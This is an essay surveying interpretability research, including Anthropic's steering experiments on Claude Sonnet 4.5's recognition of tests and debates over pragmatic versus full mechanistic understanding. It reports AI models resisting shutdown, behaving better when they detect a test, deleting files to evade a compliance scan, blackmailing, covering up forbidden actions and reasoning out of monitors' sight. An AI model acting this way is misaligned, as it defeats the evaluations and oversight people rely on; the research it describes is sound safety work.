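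The team also guesses that partial knowledge is as useful as it is because networks have some legible structure, which holds the main factors behind a behaviour. Networks also seem to have a long tail of messy rules of thumb that matter for performance, but the successes came from the legible part. If the guess is right, someone who wants to know the main reason for a behaviour can often ignore the tail. Partial knowledge would be a poor guide to behaviour that depends on the tail, such as misbehaviour that occurs only under very rare conditions.

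### Choosing a goal and a stand-in task

Nanda's team found that interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves (*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, 2025). The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged them by how closely the reconstructed activations matched the originals. The scores improved, but the error was still well above zero, and nobody could say what the smaller error would allow anyone to do. Nanda reports that the team learned little in the first half of that year and began to learn more when it asked what SAEs were useful for.

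The team now begins with a goal, which it calls a North Star, and then looks for a proxy task that researchers can try on today's models to see whether they are getting closer to the goal. For example, the goal might be to stop future models from behaving differently when someone tests them. Nobody can experiment on future models, so the proxy task is to suppress this behavior in an existing model that has it. A proxy is worth using only if success would make the researchers more confident about reaching the goal.

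Researchers try the simplest methods first. They reword the prompt, read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), steer the model, or train a probe. They develop something more complicated only if these fail.

In one case the team explained a model's behaviour with the simplest methods, without looking inside the network. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro maths problems and told it that the machine would shut down before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The chain of thought suggested that this behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, came from confusion, because the model couldn't both finish the maths and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes put the maths first. The team tested this explanation by stating in the prompt that the shutdown took priority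 over everything else, and the model then complied every time. The explanation may not hold for other models, though. Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resist shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

The team's researchers explore freely for a set period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. In one project that the team supervised, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason in writing with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. The base model backtracked fairly well when it had to continue from "Wait", so it may already have had the skill and lacked only the ability to tell when to use it. To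 test this, the researchers had the base model write and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, although nobody had worked out how either model carries out a step of reasoning.

The team is more sceptical of research on toy networks and old models such as GPT-2 small, because their quirks may not carry over to current models. The team would want a convincing link to a real goal before starting a project like the analysis of the modulo-113 network or the 26-head circuit.

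### The model that recognised its tests

The team's main example comes from Anthropic, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misbehaviour in 2025 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the technical report on the model, describes 100 invented scenarios in which a model had access to emails and files and could serve its own interests by, for example, deleting evidence or falsifying records. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

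The new model might therefore have got a perfect score because it was better behaved, or because it behaves well when it recognises a test. Gao expects testing from outside to fail in cases like this, where both explanations predict the same result. More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to write. Having a language model write them would be easiest, but that is ruled out because models can often recognise text that another language model wrote.

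Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to stop the model from recognising the tests. They first looked for directions in activation space that might represent this recognition. The team compared versions of the model from different points in training and found four SAE features that had become more active on tests of misbehaviour, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". They chose six more SAE features by other means, for instance by checking which ones were active when the model said it was in a test.

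Four further directions came from pairs of short prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each and subtracted:

v = h(fictional) − h(real)

The prompts differ by one word, so most of what they share cancels out. The remainder should point from "real" towards "fictional". Another pair contrasted an AI being tested with an AI having an ordinary conversation.

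The team then ran the scenarios again while steering the model away from one direction at a time, at every token. Steering too weakly changes nothing, and steering too strongly makes the model produce nonsense, so they set the strength by trial and error and discarded garbled answers. As a control, they did the same with ten randomly chosen SAE features.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it begin to misbehave, in at most 8–9% of the scenarios. For most directions, the rate was between 1% and 5%, or zero. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough by itself to cause it.

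In one scenario, the model received information that a compliance scan might reveal its misconduct and that it could delete the relevant files without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them. With the testing direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal answer had not mentioned a test, which suggests that recognition of a test can affect the model's behaviour without appearing in its output.

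The effect was much weaker on other tests:

| Test set | Said it looked like a test | Misbehaved normally | Misbehaved with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a chance to misbehave | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| 50 scenarios about sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Scenarios about financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of the research-sabotage scenarios. Anthropic took the results as a sign that the new model partly relied on recognising tests but had also improved in other ways.

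Google DeepMind says the experiment revealed a misbehaviour rate of roughly 8%. That was the highest result from 14 attempts, and the researchers had chosen the steering strength partly to make effects visible. Even without those choices, eight or nine cases out of 100 would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 16% in scenarios like these. The result also comes from an altered model that nobody uses. The experiment is much better evidence that the perfect score was misleading than it is for any particular rate of misbehaviour in real use.

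### What the researchers knew and why it was enough

These results are at level (c) on the scale from strong to weak. The researchers knew several directions that affect how often the model mentions tests. They knew that some of these also affect its behaviour, and that random directions don't have the same effect. They also knew that some of the SAE features involved had become more active on tests during training.

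The researchers did not know how the model detects that it is being tested, or how detecting this changes its behaviour. Anthropic notes that the change need not involve clever deception, since recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles. The features also explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour. In 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, the four features that had grown during training predicted which answers would be misaligned only slightly better than chance.

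This was enough because Anthropic only needed to know whether it could take the perfect score at face value. One well-controlled case in which weakening the recognition makes the behaviour worse shows that it could not. Researchers can establish this without knowing how the recognition affects the behaviour, just as a doctor can establish that a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing how it works. Showing that the model would never misbehave is a far larger task, and neither the directions nor the experiment would help much with it.

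In a companion post, Google DeepMind says that interpretability is good at qualitative insights but weak at being complete or precise. The team therefore avoids goals that require near-certainty, such as proving that a model is safe. It prefers to investigate single incidents, for example by asking whether a model that put a security flaw into important code was scheming or merely confused. It also builds monitors that need little compute and are useful even if they miss some cases.

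The weak point in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment is that a direction may contain more than its name suggests. If a direction mixed recognition of tests with a tendency to behave well, suppressing it would directly cause misbehaviour, and the perfect score might have been genuine. Anthropic could not rule this out, but considered it less likely because the prompts mentioned neither good nor bad behaviour and the features did not appear to encode ethics. Partial knowledge of the mechanism therefore left a doubt about the conclusion that fuller knowledge would have settled.

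The case also supports simple methods a little less clearly than Google DeepMind suggests. Nanda calls the prompt-pair technique "incredibly stupid" while praising the result, and the team stresses that years of work on SAEs did not produce anything better for this steering task. But in a second experiment, in which another AI system tested the model over long conversations, two directions stood out for causing several kinds of bad behaviour, and one of them was an SAE feature. The other came from a pair of prompts. SAE features had also helped the researchers see that the model was recognising tests more as training went on.

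The experiment did not solve the underlying problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, a model from June 2026, mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to share Gao's long-term goal of complete understanding. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team stopped making this its main focus during 2026. It now prioritises research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team tries to detect misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour after it happens. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

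One reason for the change is that incidents have become more serious. Claude and other models have broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time and what influenced its decision. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

The other reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens only in the activations, monitors that read them become more important.

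In 2025 Google DeepMind was impressed by how much it could learn from the chain of thought alone, as in the shutdown experiment. Lindsey expects the chain of thought to become less reliable. Google DeepMind and Lindsey's team both accept incomplete explanations, but they may come to disagree about how often researchers will need to look inside the network.

Lindsey is also cautious about the new tools that turn activations into text. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so they still fall some way short of the reliable scan that Amodei hoped for.

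The change of course by two leading teams is only moderate evidence against aiming for complete understanding. Both had tried the ambitious approach and knew its difficulties well, but they also based their decision partly on how soon they wanted results. Google DeepMind wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results that would matter if AGI arrives in two to five. Someone who expects AGI much later could accept everything the two teams say about current methods and still work on a full account.

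### Planning for results and scientific discovery

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the way Google DeepMind chooses its projects. Ngo thinks that asking which work will have the most impact, or which will pay off within ten years, steers researchers away from important scientific discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo connects this with a wider habit in AI safety of looking for small improvements and no longer trying to solve the whole problem. He was not aiming this broader criticism mainly at Google DeepMind, whose approach he considers more principled than much of the other work he criticises.

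One participant in the same discussion replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. On this view, people can greatly reduce the risks from AI without understanding intelligence from first principles, and most people would probably reject the idea that they must gain that understanding or perish. Another participant pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the research that made AI powerful and potentially dangerous. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, and that researchers later set this goal aside to improve measurable performance.

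Historical examples and counts of small improvements don't settle the question. Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded, and their examples don't show how many equally curious people found nothing useful. Counting small improvements understates the value of large discoveries, which made many of those improvements possible. The underlying disagreement is about whether developers can reduce the risk piece by piece. If they can, a method that exposes one misleading test is worth having. But if a single hidden fault can make all the other precautions worthless, many such methods together might still not be enough.

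Google DeepMind's team accepts part of the objection. It says that undirected research might well produce the most important insights, that some of the field should pursue it, and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. It also thinks that researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. The two-week limit is meant to make researchers decide consciously whether to continue, and those who see signs of progress may do so.

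The Sonnet 4.5 case fits Ngo's view better than one might expect. According to Google DeepMind, it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The model then blackmailed people more often in the tests, and the team explored further. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not particularly helpful along the way. Google DeepMind thinks this exploratory approach works unusually well for Lindsey's team because the team has good judgement and early access to new models, which leave a lot to discover. Most researchers don't have either advantage to the same degree.

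### When a task score replaces understanding

Another critic calls pragmatic interpretability a trap. Research can succeed by teaching people something about a model or by improving a score on a task, and one doesn't guarantee the other. Looking inside a model takes extra work, but the pragmatic approach compares the results with those of easier methods that never look inside. The critic expects that, over time, the projects that survive will be those that improve scores, whether or not anyone learns anything from them. One of the critic's examples is verbalizers, whose fluent descriptions of a model's activations may be useful without showing how the model works.

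The Sonnet 4.5 case gives this worry some support. It is the Google DeepMind team's favourite example of success, but the team itself says the key result was an application and did not concern understanding. The mechanism was left for later research.

The team answers that a task can test understanding directly. Researchers can try to discover a goal that someone has hidden in a model, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop it from deceiving a user. If they believe that a single direction controls refusal, they can predict that removing it will make the model answer requests it would normally refuse. These tasks are hard to pass without learning something true about the model. They do not reward knowledge that has no visible consequences yet, so the critic's concern still applies to basic research.

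A score can also stop measuring what matters once people try to improve it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that reacts only when a model openly writes that it should lie. Such a detector could do very well on a test set and still miss every strategic lie. The team tells researchers to keep looking for such gaps and to change the proxy task when it no longer matches the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the team's new direction, objects that this advice doesn't explain how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped working.

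The work on Sonnet 4.5 came close to this problem. How often the model mentions a test is an obvious proxy for how often it recognises one, but several directions eliminated the mentions in blackmail scenarios without making the model more likely to blackmail. A team that looked only at the mentions could have concluded that the model no longer recognised the tests and that its good behaviour was genuine. Optimising for misbehaviour would have been just as misleading, because a long enough search might find a direction that makes any model behave badly. The researchers had to look at both measures and the transcripts to form a judgement.

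### What would change each side's mind

Google DeepMind wants to judge every approach, including full reverse engineering, by how well it works on useful tasks. The team says it will gladly accept a very complicated method that clearly beats the simple ones on a task that matters, but a lower approximation error would not persuade it. A perfect account of how a small model closes quotation marks would mean little to the team unless it helped with something else. By Gao's metrics, however, the Sonnet 4.5 experiment achieved almost nothing, because it explained no part of the network well enough for the explanation to replace that part.

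Ngo's position is harder to test. If nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, ten years without practical results would be only weak evidence against the research that might lead to them. The critic who describes the trap mainly wants researchers to state which kind of success they are aiming for, so that nobody mistakes a better score for better understanding.

Gao and Google DeepMind would both give weight to correct predictions about new situations. Gao and colleagues, for instance, made a prediction from their bracket circuit that tested their explanation and exposed a practical weakness. A similar test on a current model could compare the two approaches. Before a company trains its next version, one group could study the mechanism by which the model recognises tests, while another used only prompts, probes and the chain of thought. Both would then predict whether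 the old steering direction will still work in the new version. The result would show whether knowing the mechanism gives the early warning that Gao expects.

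## The case that little of use can be extracted

Gao and Google DeepMind disagree about how much of a network people need to understand, but both expect to learn something useful by looking inside. Sceptics doubt this for three reasons that people often confuse. A trained network may have no description that a person could read. Or such a description may exist, but nobody has a way to find it. Or people could find it, but it wouldn't be worth the effort because easier methods do the same jobs. A good reply to one of these claims may not answer the others.

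### Does a readable description exist?

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people understand the code far better than the weights. They think real understanding requires a compact description, which lets people vary the idea and apply it to new problems. The architecture, the loss and the rule for adjusting the weights can be described compactly, but the training data cannot, and most of the knowledge in a trained network comes from the data.

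People who hold this view illustrate it with games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to never lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well. Suppose a reasonable game of Go has 800 moves with 100 choices each, which gives 100⁸⁰⁰ or 10¹⁶⁰⁰ games. A piece of advice that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and singling out one game would take more than 5,000 pieces of advice that each halve the number remaining.

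Recognising everyday objects also depends on many arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that uses them has to store them.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply similar reasoning to current models. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can hold only about a paragraph of explanation in short-term memory. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, developers could presumably have built something far smaller. A shorter explanation also leaves out unusual cases where simple rules fail, and the risks often lie in those cases.

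These are strong arguments against a short account of everything a large model does, but they don't show that every part of the model lacks one. A page of trigonometry, for instance, explains most of what the modulo-113 network's weights do. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that a simplified model of eye movements might have practical uses, and that people may one day understand a trained image classifier. A description can also be useful without being short. Nobody can compress a telephone directory into a paragraph, for example, but anyone who knows that the names are in alphabetical order can use it.

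Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked on splitting weight matrices into simple pieces, made a similar point in a 2023 debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie. Segerie, an AI safety researcher, had just published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), a long critique of the field. According to the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), Bushnaq agreed that some of a network is just stored data, but thought that this part was relatively easy to understand, like a database. He thought the hard part was understanding the algorithm that determines what to look up and when.

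Bushnaq also gave a reason to expect that algorithm to be short. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights. A polynomial with as many adjustable numbers, fitted to the same text, would do terribly on new sentences because it would in effect be a giant lookup table, but GPT-3 handles them well. Bushnaq argued from statistical theory that a fitted function that works on new data must be simple in some sense, and that what GPT-3 computes must therefore have a shorter description than its list of weights.

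The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which corrects an older measure of a model's complexity. The older measure, the Bayesian information criterion, adds a penalty of d log n for a model with d parameters fitted to n data points. It assumes that every setting of the parameters gives a different function, which is false for neural networks. The function y = w₁w₂x, for example, has two weights, but only their product matters. The settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (4, 1.5) all give y = 6x, and they lie on a curve of equally good settings. The corrected penalty is therefore log n instead of 2 log n. In the simplest cases, if the best settings form a k-dimensional surface, the penalty is

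(d − k) log n

Bushnaq's claim is that training finds solutions whose effective number of parameters, d − k, is far below the number of weights.

Segerie thought this was one of the best arguments for interpretability he had heard, but replied that a short description isn't necessarily one that people can understand. A commenter on the transcript added that a trillion weights might reduce to an effective 100 million parameters, still far too many for a person to understand. Bushnaq had acknowledged making an "additional leap of faith" by assuming that the short description looks like an algorithm with steps. Learning theory doesn't establish that, so researchers have to look for such steps in real weights.

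The philosophical case for extraction has the same gap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network copes with new data because training has built regularities of the world into it. On their view, the internal steps that use these regularities already explain the network's outputs, and researchers can try to extract them. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the network's activations at each layer. By this standard, one explanation can be right and another wrong even when both predict the same outputs.

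Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. A network might rely on "alien concepts", which matter to its computation but no person could grasp. Interpretability can succeed only if most of a network's important behaviour doesn't depend on such concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the weak form of the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and offer it as a conjecture without arguing for it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, are more hopeful, because scientists have often invented concepts for unfamiliar things. That is a reason to try, but those scientists were not studying systems that might come to know more than they did.

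Bushnaq and the two 2019 sceptics largely agree that success would mean knowing a network's algorithm well enough to write a comparable program by hand, without training anything. Nobody has done this for a large language model.

### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

Even if a readable description exists, researchers still need methods that lead to it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the standard methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood completely. It was used in early home computers, and the Atari games console had a virtually identical chip. Another team had photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its 3,510 switching transistors and their connections, so that a computer could simulate every transistor.

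Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts that carry it out. Those parts might add two numbers held in small stores called registers and save the result. The adding unit is built from smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would recover anything like this description.

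They ran the opening seconds of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each as a behaviour of an animal. Then they disabled one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

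Each transistor does a small general job, such as part of an addition, and isn't specific to any game. But a researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the 186 transistors include "Donkey Kong transistors".

Other analyses were also only partly right. The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the ones Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of how regions of the chip influence each other correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results. For *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but the results did not reveal the cycle of reading, decoding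 and carrying out instructions.

These findings are at levels (c) and (d) on the scale from strong to weak, and collecting more of them didn't produce an explanation. Some could still be useful, since someone who only wanted to stop one of the three games from starting could pick a transistor from the list. But Jonas and Kording doubt that the list would apply to other games, and someone who knew only the list couldn't tell whether it did.

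The study weakens a common reply to sceptics. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study despite the difficulty, because networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. The chip was also closed and deterministic, and the researchers could record and change anything in its simulation, but that wasn't enough for them to understand it. In one respect the chip should have been easier to understand than a network, because people had designed its parts as well as the process that made it.

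Kästner and Crook list three advantages of studying networks rather than brains: researchers know the architecture, training data and weights completely, they can run any experiment they like, and they can build networks that are easier to study. Jonas and Kording had close equivalents of the first two. The third is more promising, since Gao and colleagues got smaller circuits by training sparse networks.

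Still, the study is less discouraging for network research than it first appears. Jonas and Kording deliberately applied the methods naively. They think that disabling transistors would have taught them much more if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had had a theory that predicted them. Interpretability researchers often have both that kind of control and that kind of theory. Wang and colleagues chose sentences that differed only in their names, which isolates one small computation much better than a whole video game does. Nanda and colleagues could recognise rotation in the modulo-113 network because they knew the relevant mathematics. Researchers have neither advantage when they don't know what they are looking for, as with a hidden aim in a new model.

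Bushnaq used the same comparison to criticise much of the field's work. He said that looking for the meaning of a single neuron is like recording the activity of a laptop's transistors and asking which one belongs to the web browser. A better approach, in his view, would first translate the transistor activity into program code, where the browser and the operating system are largely separate. In 2023 Bushnaq thought the modulo-113 study was the only one that had probably got its network's algorithm right.

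Kästner and Crook's best example of success is a group of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They recommend studying networks as biologists study organisms, by dividing a behaviour into functions, finding the part that performs each one, and then trying to put the system back together. Chris Olah and colleagues did this for about 50,000 weights in the classifier's early layers. They found that detectors for short edges feed into detectors for lines, which combine into detectors for curves. To check that the neurons were not just responding to particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves in different colours, with and without filling. One of the researchers then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did.

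Rebuilding a part is a much harder test than any that Jonas and Kording's analyses had passed. But one commenter on Segerie's post estimated that the curve work explained only about half of the loss, and probably well under a tenth of the information, since the last improvements in a network's performance take by far the most parameters. The curve work shows that biologists' strategies can work on networks, but it is weak evidence about concepts unfamiliar to people, because it covers a visual skill whose building blocks people could already recognise.

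### The practical record

Hendrycks and Hiscott expect attempts to explain neural networks part by part to fail because networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that no single part has. Meteorologists, for example, don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules. *The limited upside of interpretability* adds that running a complex AI agent in its actual environment may be the quickest way to predict its behaviour, in which case studying its internal data would offer no shortcut. However, the post considers it realistic that coarse models could make reliable predictions.

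Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that the return on investment so far has been "roughly nonexistent." Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determined a network's answer. In a 2020 study, some of these maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the network with random values, so they could not have been showing what it had learned. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a second dataset and found a different pattern. DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for one task, and those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly. In 2025 Google DeepMind cut back its work on SAEs, which had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

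This is a poor record, but the examples don't all count equally against reverse engineering. Saliency maps are weaker evidence because they show which parts of an input mattered and were never meant to describe a mechanism. The Chinchilla result is stronger evidence because it concerns a circuit in a large model, and the explanation of that circuit failed on inputs close to those the researchers had studied.

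Potts replies that analysis has improved AI systems. In 2013 two researchers used a new way of visualising a network to find a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads later helped others design alternatives to the transformer. Potts concedes that safety is different, and in August 2025 had no safety success to cite. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, people noticed from its behaviour. Developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions, and as far as the public knows, no study of its circuits played any part.

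Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, published soon afterwards, are at least a partial success because they changed how people should read a safety test. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, by Orgad, Barez and colleagues, proposes judging interpretability by whether it supports concrete decisions outside the field, and the experiments would do well by that standard.

Hendrycks and Hiscott might welcome the Sonnet result too, because they don't oppose looking inside networks. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity spread over many neurons, such as the directions that Anthropic computed from pairs of prompts. Hendrycks has used it to make models more honest and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. Models often keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, and Hendrycks and Hiscott take this as evidence that single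 parts matter less than how the whole is organised. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to levels (a) and (b), and they are optimistic about level (c).

### Would the description be worth finding?

Segerie's main argument in the 2023 post is that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. This would matter even if the methods worked. The central example is deception. If DeepMind announced that it had caught one of its models deceiving people, Segerie would expect the researchers to have relied mainly on ordinary prompting.

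One proposed use of interpretability is to list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie objects that a feature is not good or bad in itself, because one that responds to guns might belong to a model that plans violence or one that recognises threats. There might also be no feature specific to deception. Segerie quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who notes that a model with no chance to seize power need not be planning to do so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plans for finding itself in a jungle. The model might still seize power if it got the chance.

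Segerie also doubts that interpretability helps people predict what future systems will do. Researchers discovered grokking, the delayed jump in the modulo-113 network's accuracy, from test scores and explained it only afterwards. Some dangers would remain even with a complete explanation, just as nuclear weapons remain dangerous although physicists understand them very well.

Segerie would instead build AI systems that do their complex reasoning in plain English, so that people can monitor it. One version combines several weaker language models that send each other readable messages. At one training programme for AI safety researchers in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability, and Segerie thought many of the people working on them would do more good in other technical work or in AI governance.

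The case for reading a model's reasoning has weakened since Segerie put about 60% on the hypothesis that models would need to write out complex reasoning in English. A commenter on Segerie's post replied that a deceptive model need not write its deception down legibly, and that the alternatives to interpretability are even harder. Lindsey has since reported that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This supports the commenter, though it doesn't show that interpretability will do better.

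Richard Ngo objected that nobody can foresee the uses of a major scientific discovery, an objection he later also made to Google DeepMind. Segerie answered that people could defend almost any research in the same way. This answer is fair but limited. Unforeseeable benefits are a reason to fund basic research in general, but choosing between projects requires some evidence about which are likely to succeed.

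In the debate, Bushnaq conceded that interpretability then had basically no practical use, and compared it to the early days of quantum mechanics. Bushnaq wanted to continue because tests of behaviour may stop working once AI systems are much more capable than the people testing them. Kästner and Crook add that the work may take less effort than it seems, because models for similar tasks tend to develop similar internal organisation, so findings about one may apply to the next. They also think the slowness of the work could help, because political institutions would have more time to react if regulators required an explanation before anyone used an AI system where mistakes are dangerous.

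*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Segerie, takes the critique to mean that interpretability makes no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of plausible futures. This is much harder to show than the claim that a particular method has lost to one that needs fewer resources on a particular task. Even in 2023, Segerie did not rule out every use of interpretability, and called finding a model's goal and replacing it with a better one promising. In a later comment on the post, Segerie was more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of SAEs and representation engineering, but still thought the original advice about priorities was sound.

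## Whether trained weights contain program-like parts

Bushnaq's leap of faith was that the short description of a network would look like an algorithm. For this to be true, the weights would need to contain reusable variables, separable modules with narrow interfaces, and steps that a person can state one at a time, as written programs do. Researchers have looked for this kind of structure in networks ranging from a handful of neurons to trillions of weights. Their findings depend a good deal on the size of the network and on how strictly they define a readable part.

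### What software engineers can rely on

People who reverse engineer a program usually have only its machine code, the basic instructions that a processor runs. The compiler that produced these instructions from source code discarded the comments and most of the names. A readable version is still possible because somebody once understood the program as text. The instructions also still form functions, which are blocks that other parts of the program can call. A function usually interacts with the rest of the program through a few values that it receives and returns, so an engineer can study one function, give it a name such as "check_password", and stop thinking about its contents.

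Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field, compared neural networks to compiled computer programs in a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. In his comparison, the weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to the machine's memory, and a feature to a variable. Olah took the comparison seriously because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs. The weights, like a program's code, are a finite description of how every input is processed. But a person can follow a program only after dividing its memory into variables, so Olah concluded that researchers first need to find the equivalent units in a network.

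The comparison breaks down in several places:

| | Compiled program | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A person wrote one | None ever existed |
| Variables | Two values rarely occupy the same place in memory at the same moment | Features may share neurons at the same moment |
| Functions | Many parts of the program call a single copy | Each layer has its own weights, so training may have to learn an operation again at every depth that needs it |
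| Interfaces | A function receives and returns a few values | A layer can read everything that earlier layers have written |
| Steps | The processor runs only the instructions that the input requires | In an ordinary (dense) network, every layer runs in full on every input |

Programmers keep interfaces narrow because they or their colleagues will have to change the code later. But gradient descent, the usual training procedure, only lowers the loss, so a solution spread over ten thousand weights is as good as a tidy one with the same loss.

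Some features of training and architecture do favour organised structure, though. A part that helps with many inputs lowers the loss on all of them, so training encourages reusable parts. A transformer also applies the same weights at every position in a text, so an operation learned once works anywhere in a sentence. Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons are at least a reasonable place to look for variables. We should therefore expect some reuse, but we have much less reason to expect clean boundaries between the parts.

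### Two algorithms for the same sums

In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah says that the same features and circuits form even in networks with different architectures and training data. He compares this to the similar anatomies of different animals. If whole algorithms also recurred, researchers could look for the same program in different networks, even though nobody had written it.

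In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks can learn different methods even for modular addition, which is adding on a clock. They trained many small networks on this task and varied settings such as the width of the network and how much its attention layer was constrained. Some networks learned the Clock, the group's name for the rotation method used by the modulo-113 network. Others learned the Pizza, a method that nobody had described before.

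Both methods place the numbers on circles. The Clock then multiplies coordinates together to add the two angles. The Pizza begins by averaging the two points, which is all that an attention layer can do if it has to weight both inputs equally. With w = 2πk/113, as before, the average is

cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The direction of this point depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum modulo 113 fall on one line through the centre of the circle. The lines cut the disc like a pizza, and the later layers have to work out which line the average is on. They can do this with absolute values, since two ReLU neurons together compute |x|. The score for a candidate answer c is then roughly

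|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand factor is the Clock's score. The left-hand factor, which the Clock doesn't have, shrinks the score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Both 75 + 75 and 100 + 50 give 37, but at k = 1 the left-hand factor is 1 for the first sum and 0.18 for the second. At k = 14 the factor for the second sum is 0.82, so a network that uses several frequencies still gets the answer right.

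The answers alone therefore don't show which of the two methods a network used. The group distinguished the methods partly by checking whether the scores changed with the distance between a and b. Some networks ran both methods in parallel, and others used more complicated procedures.

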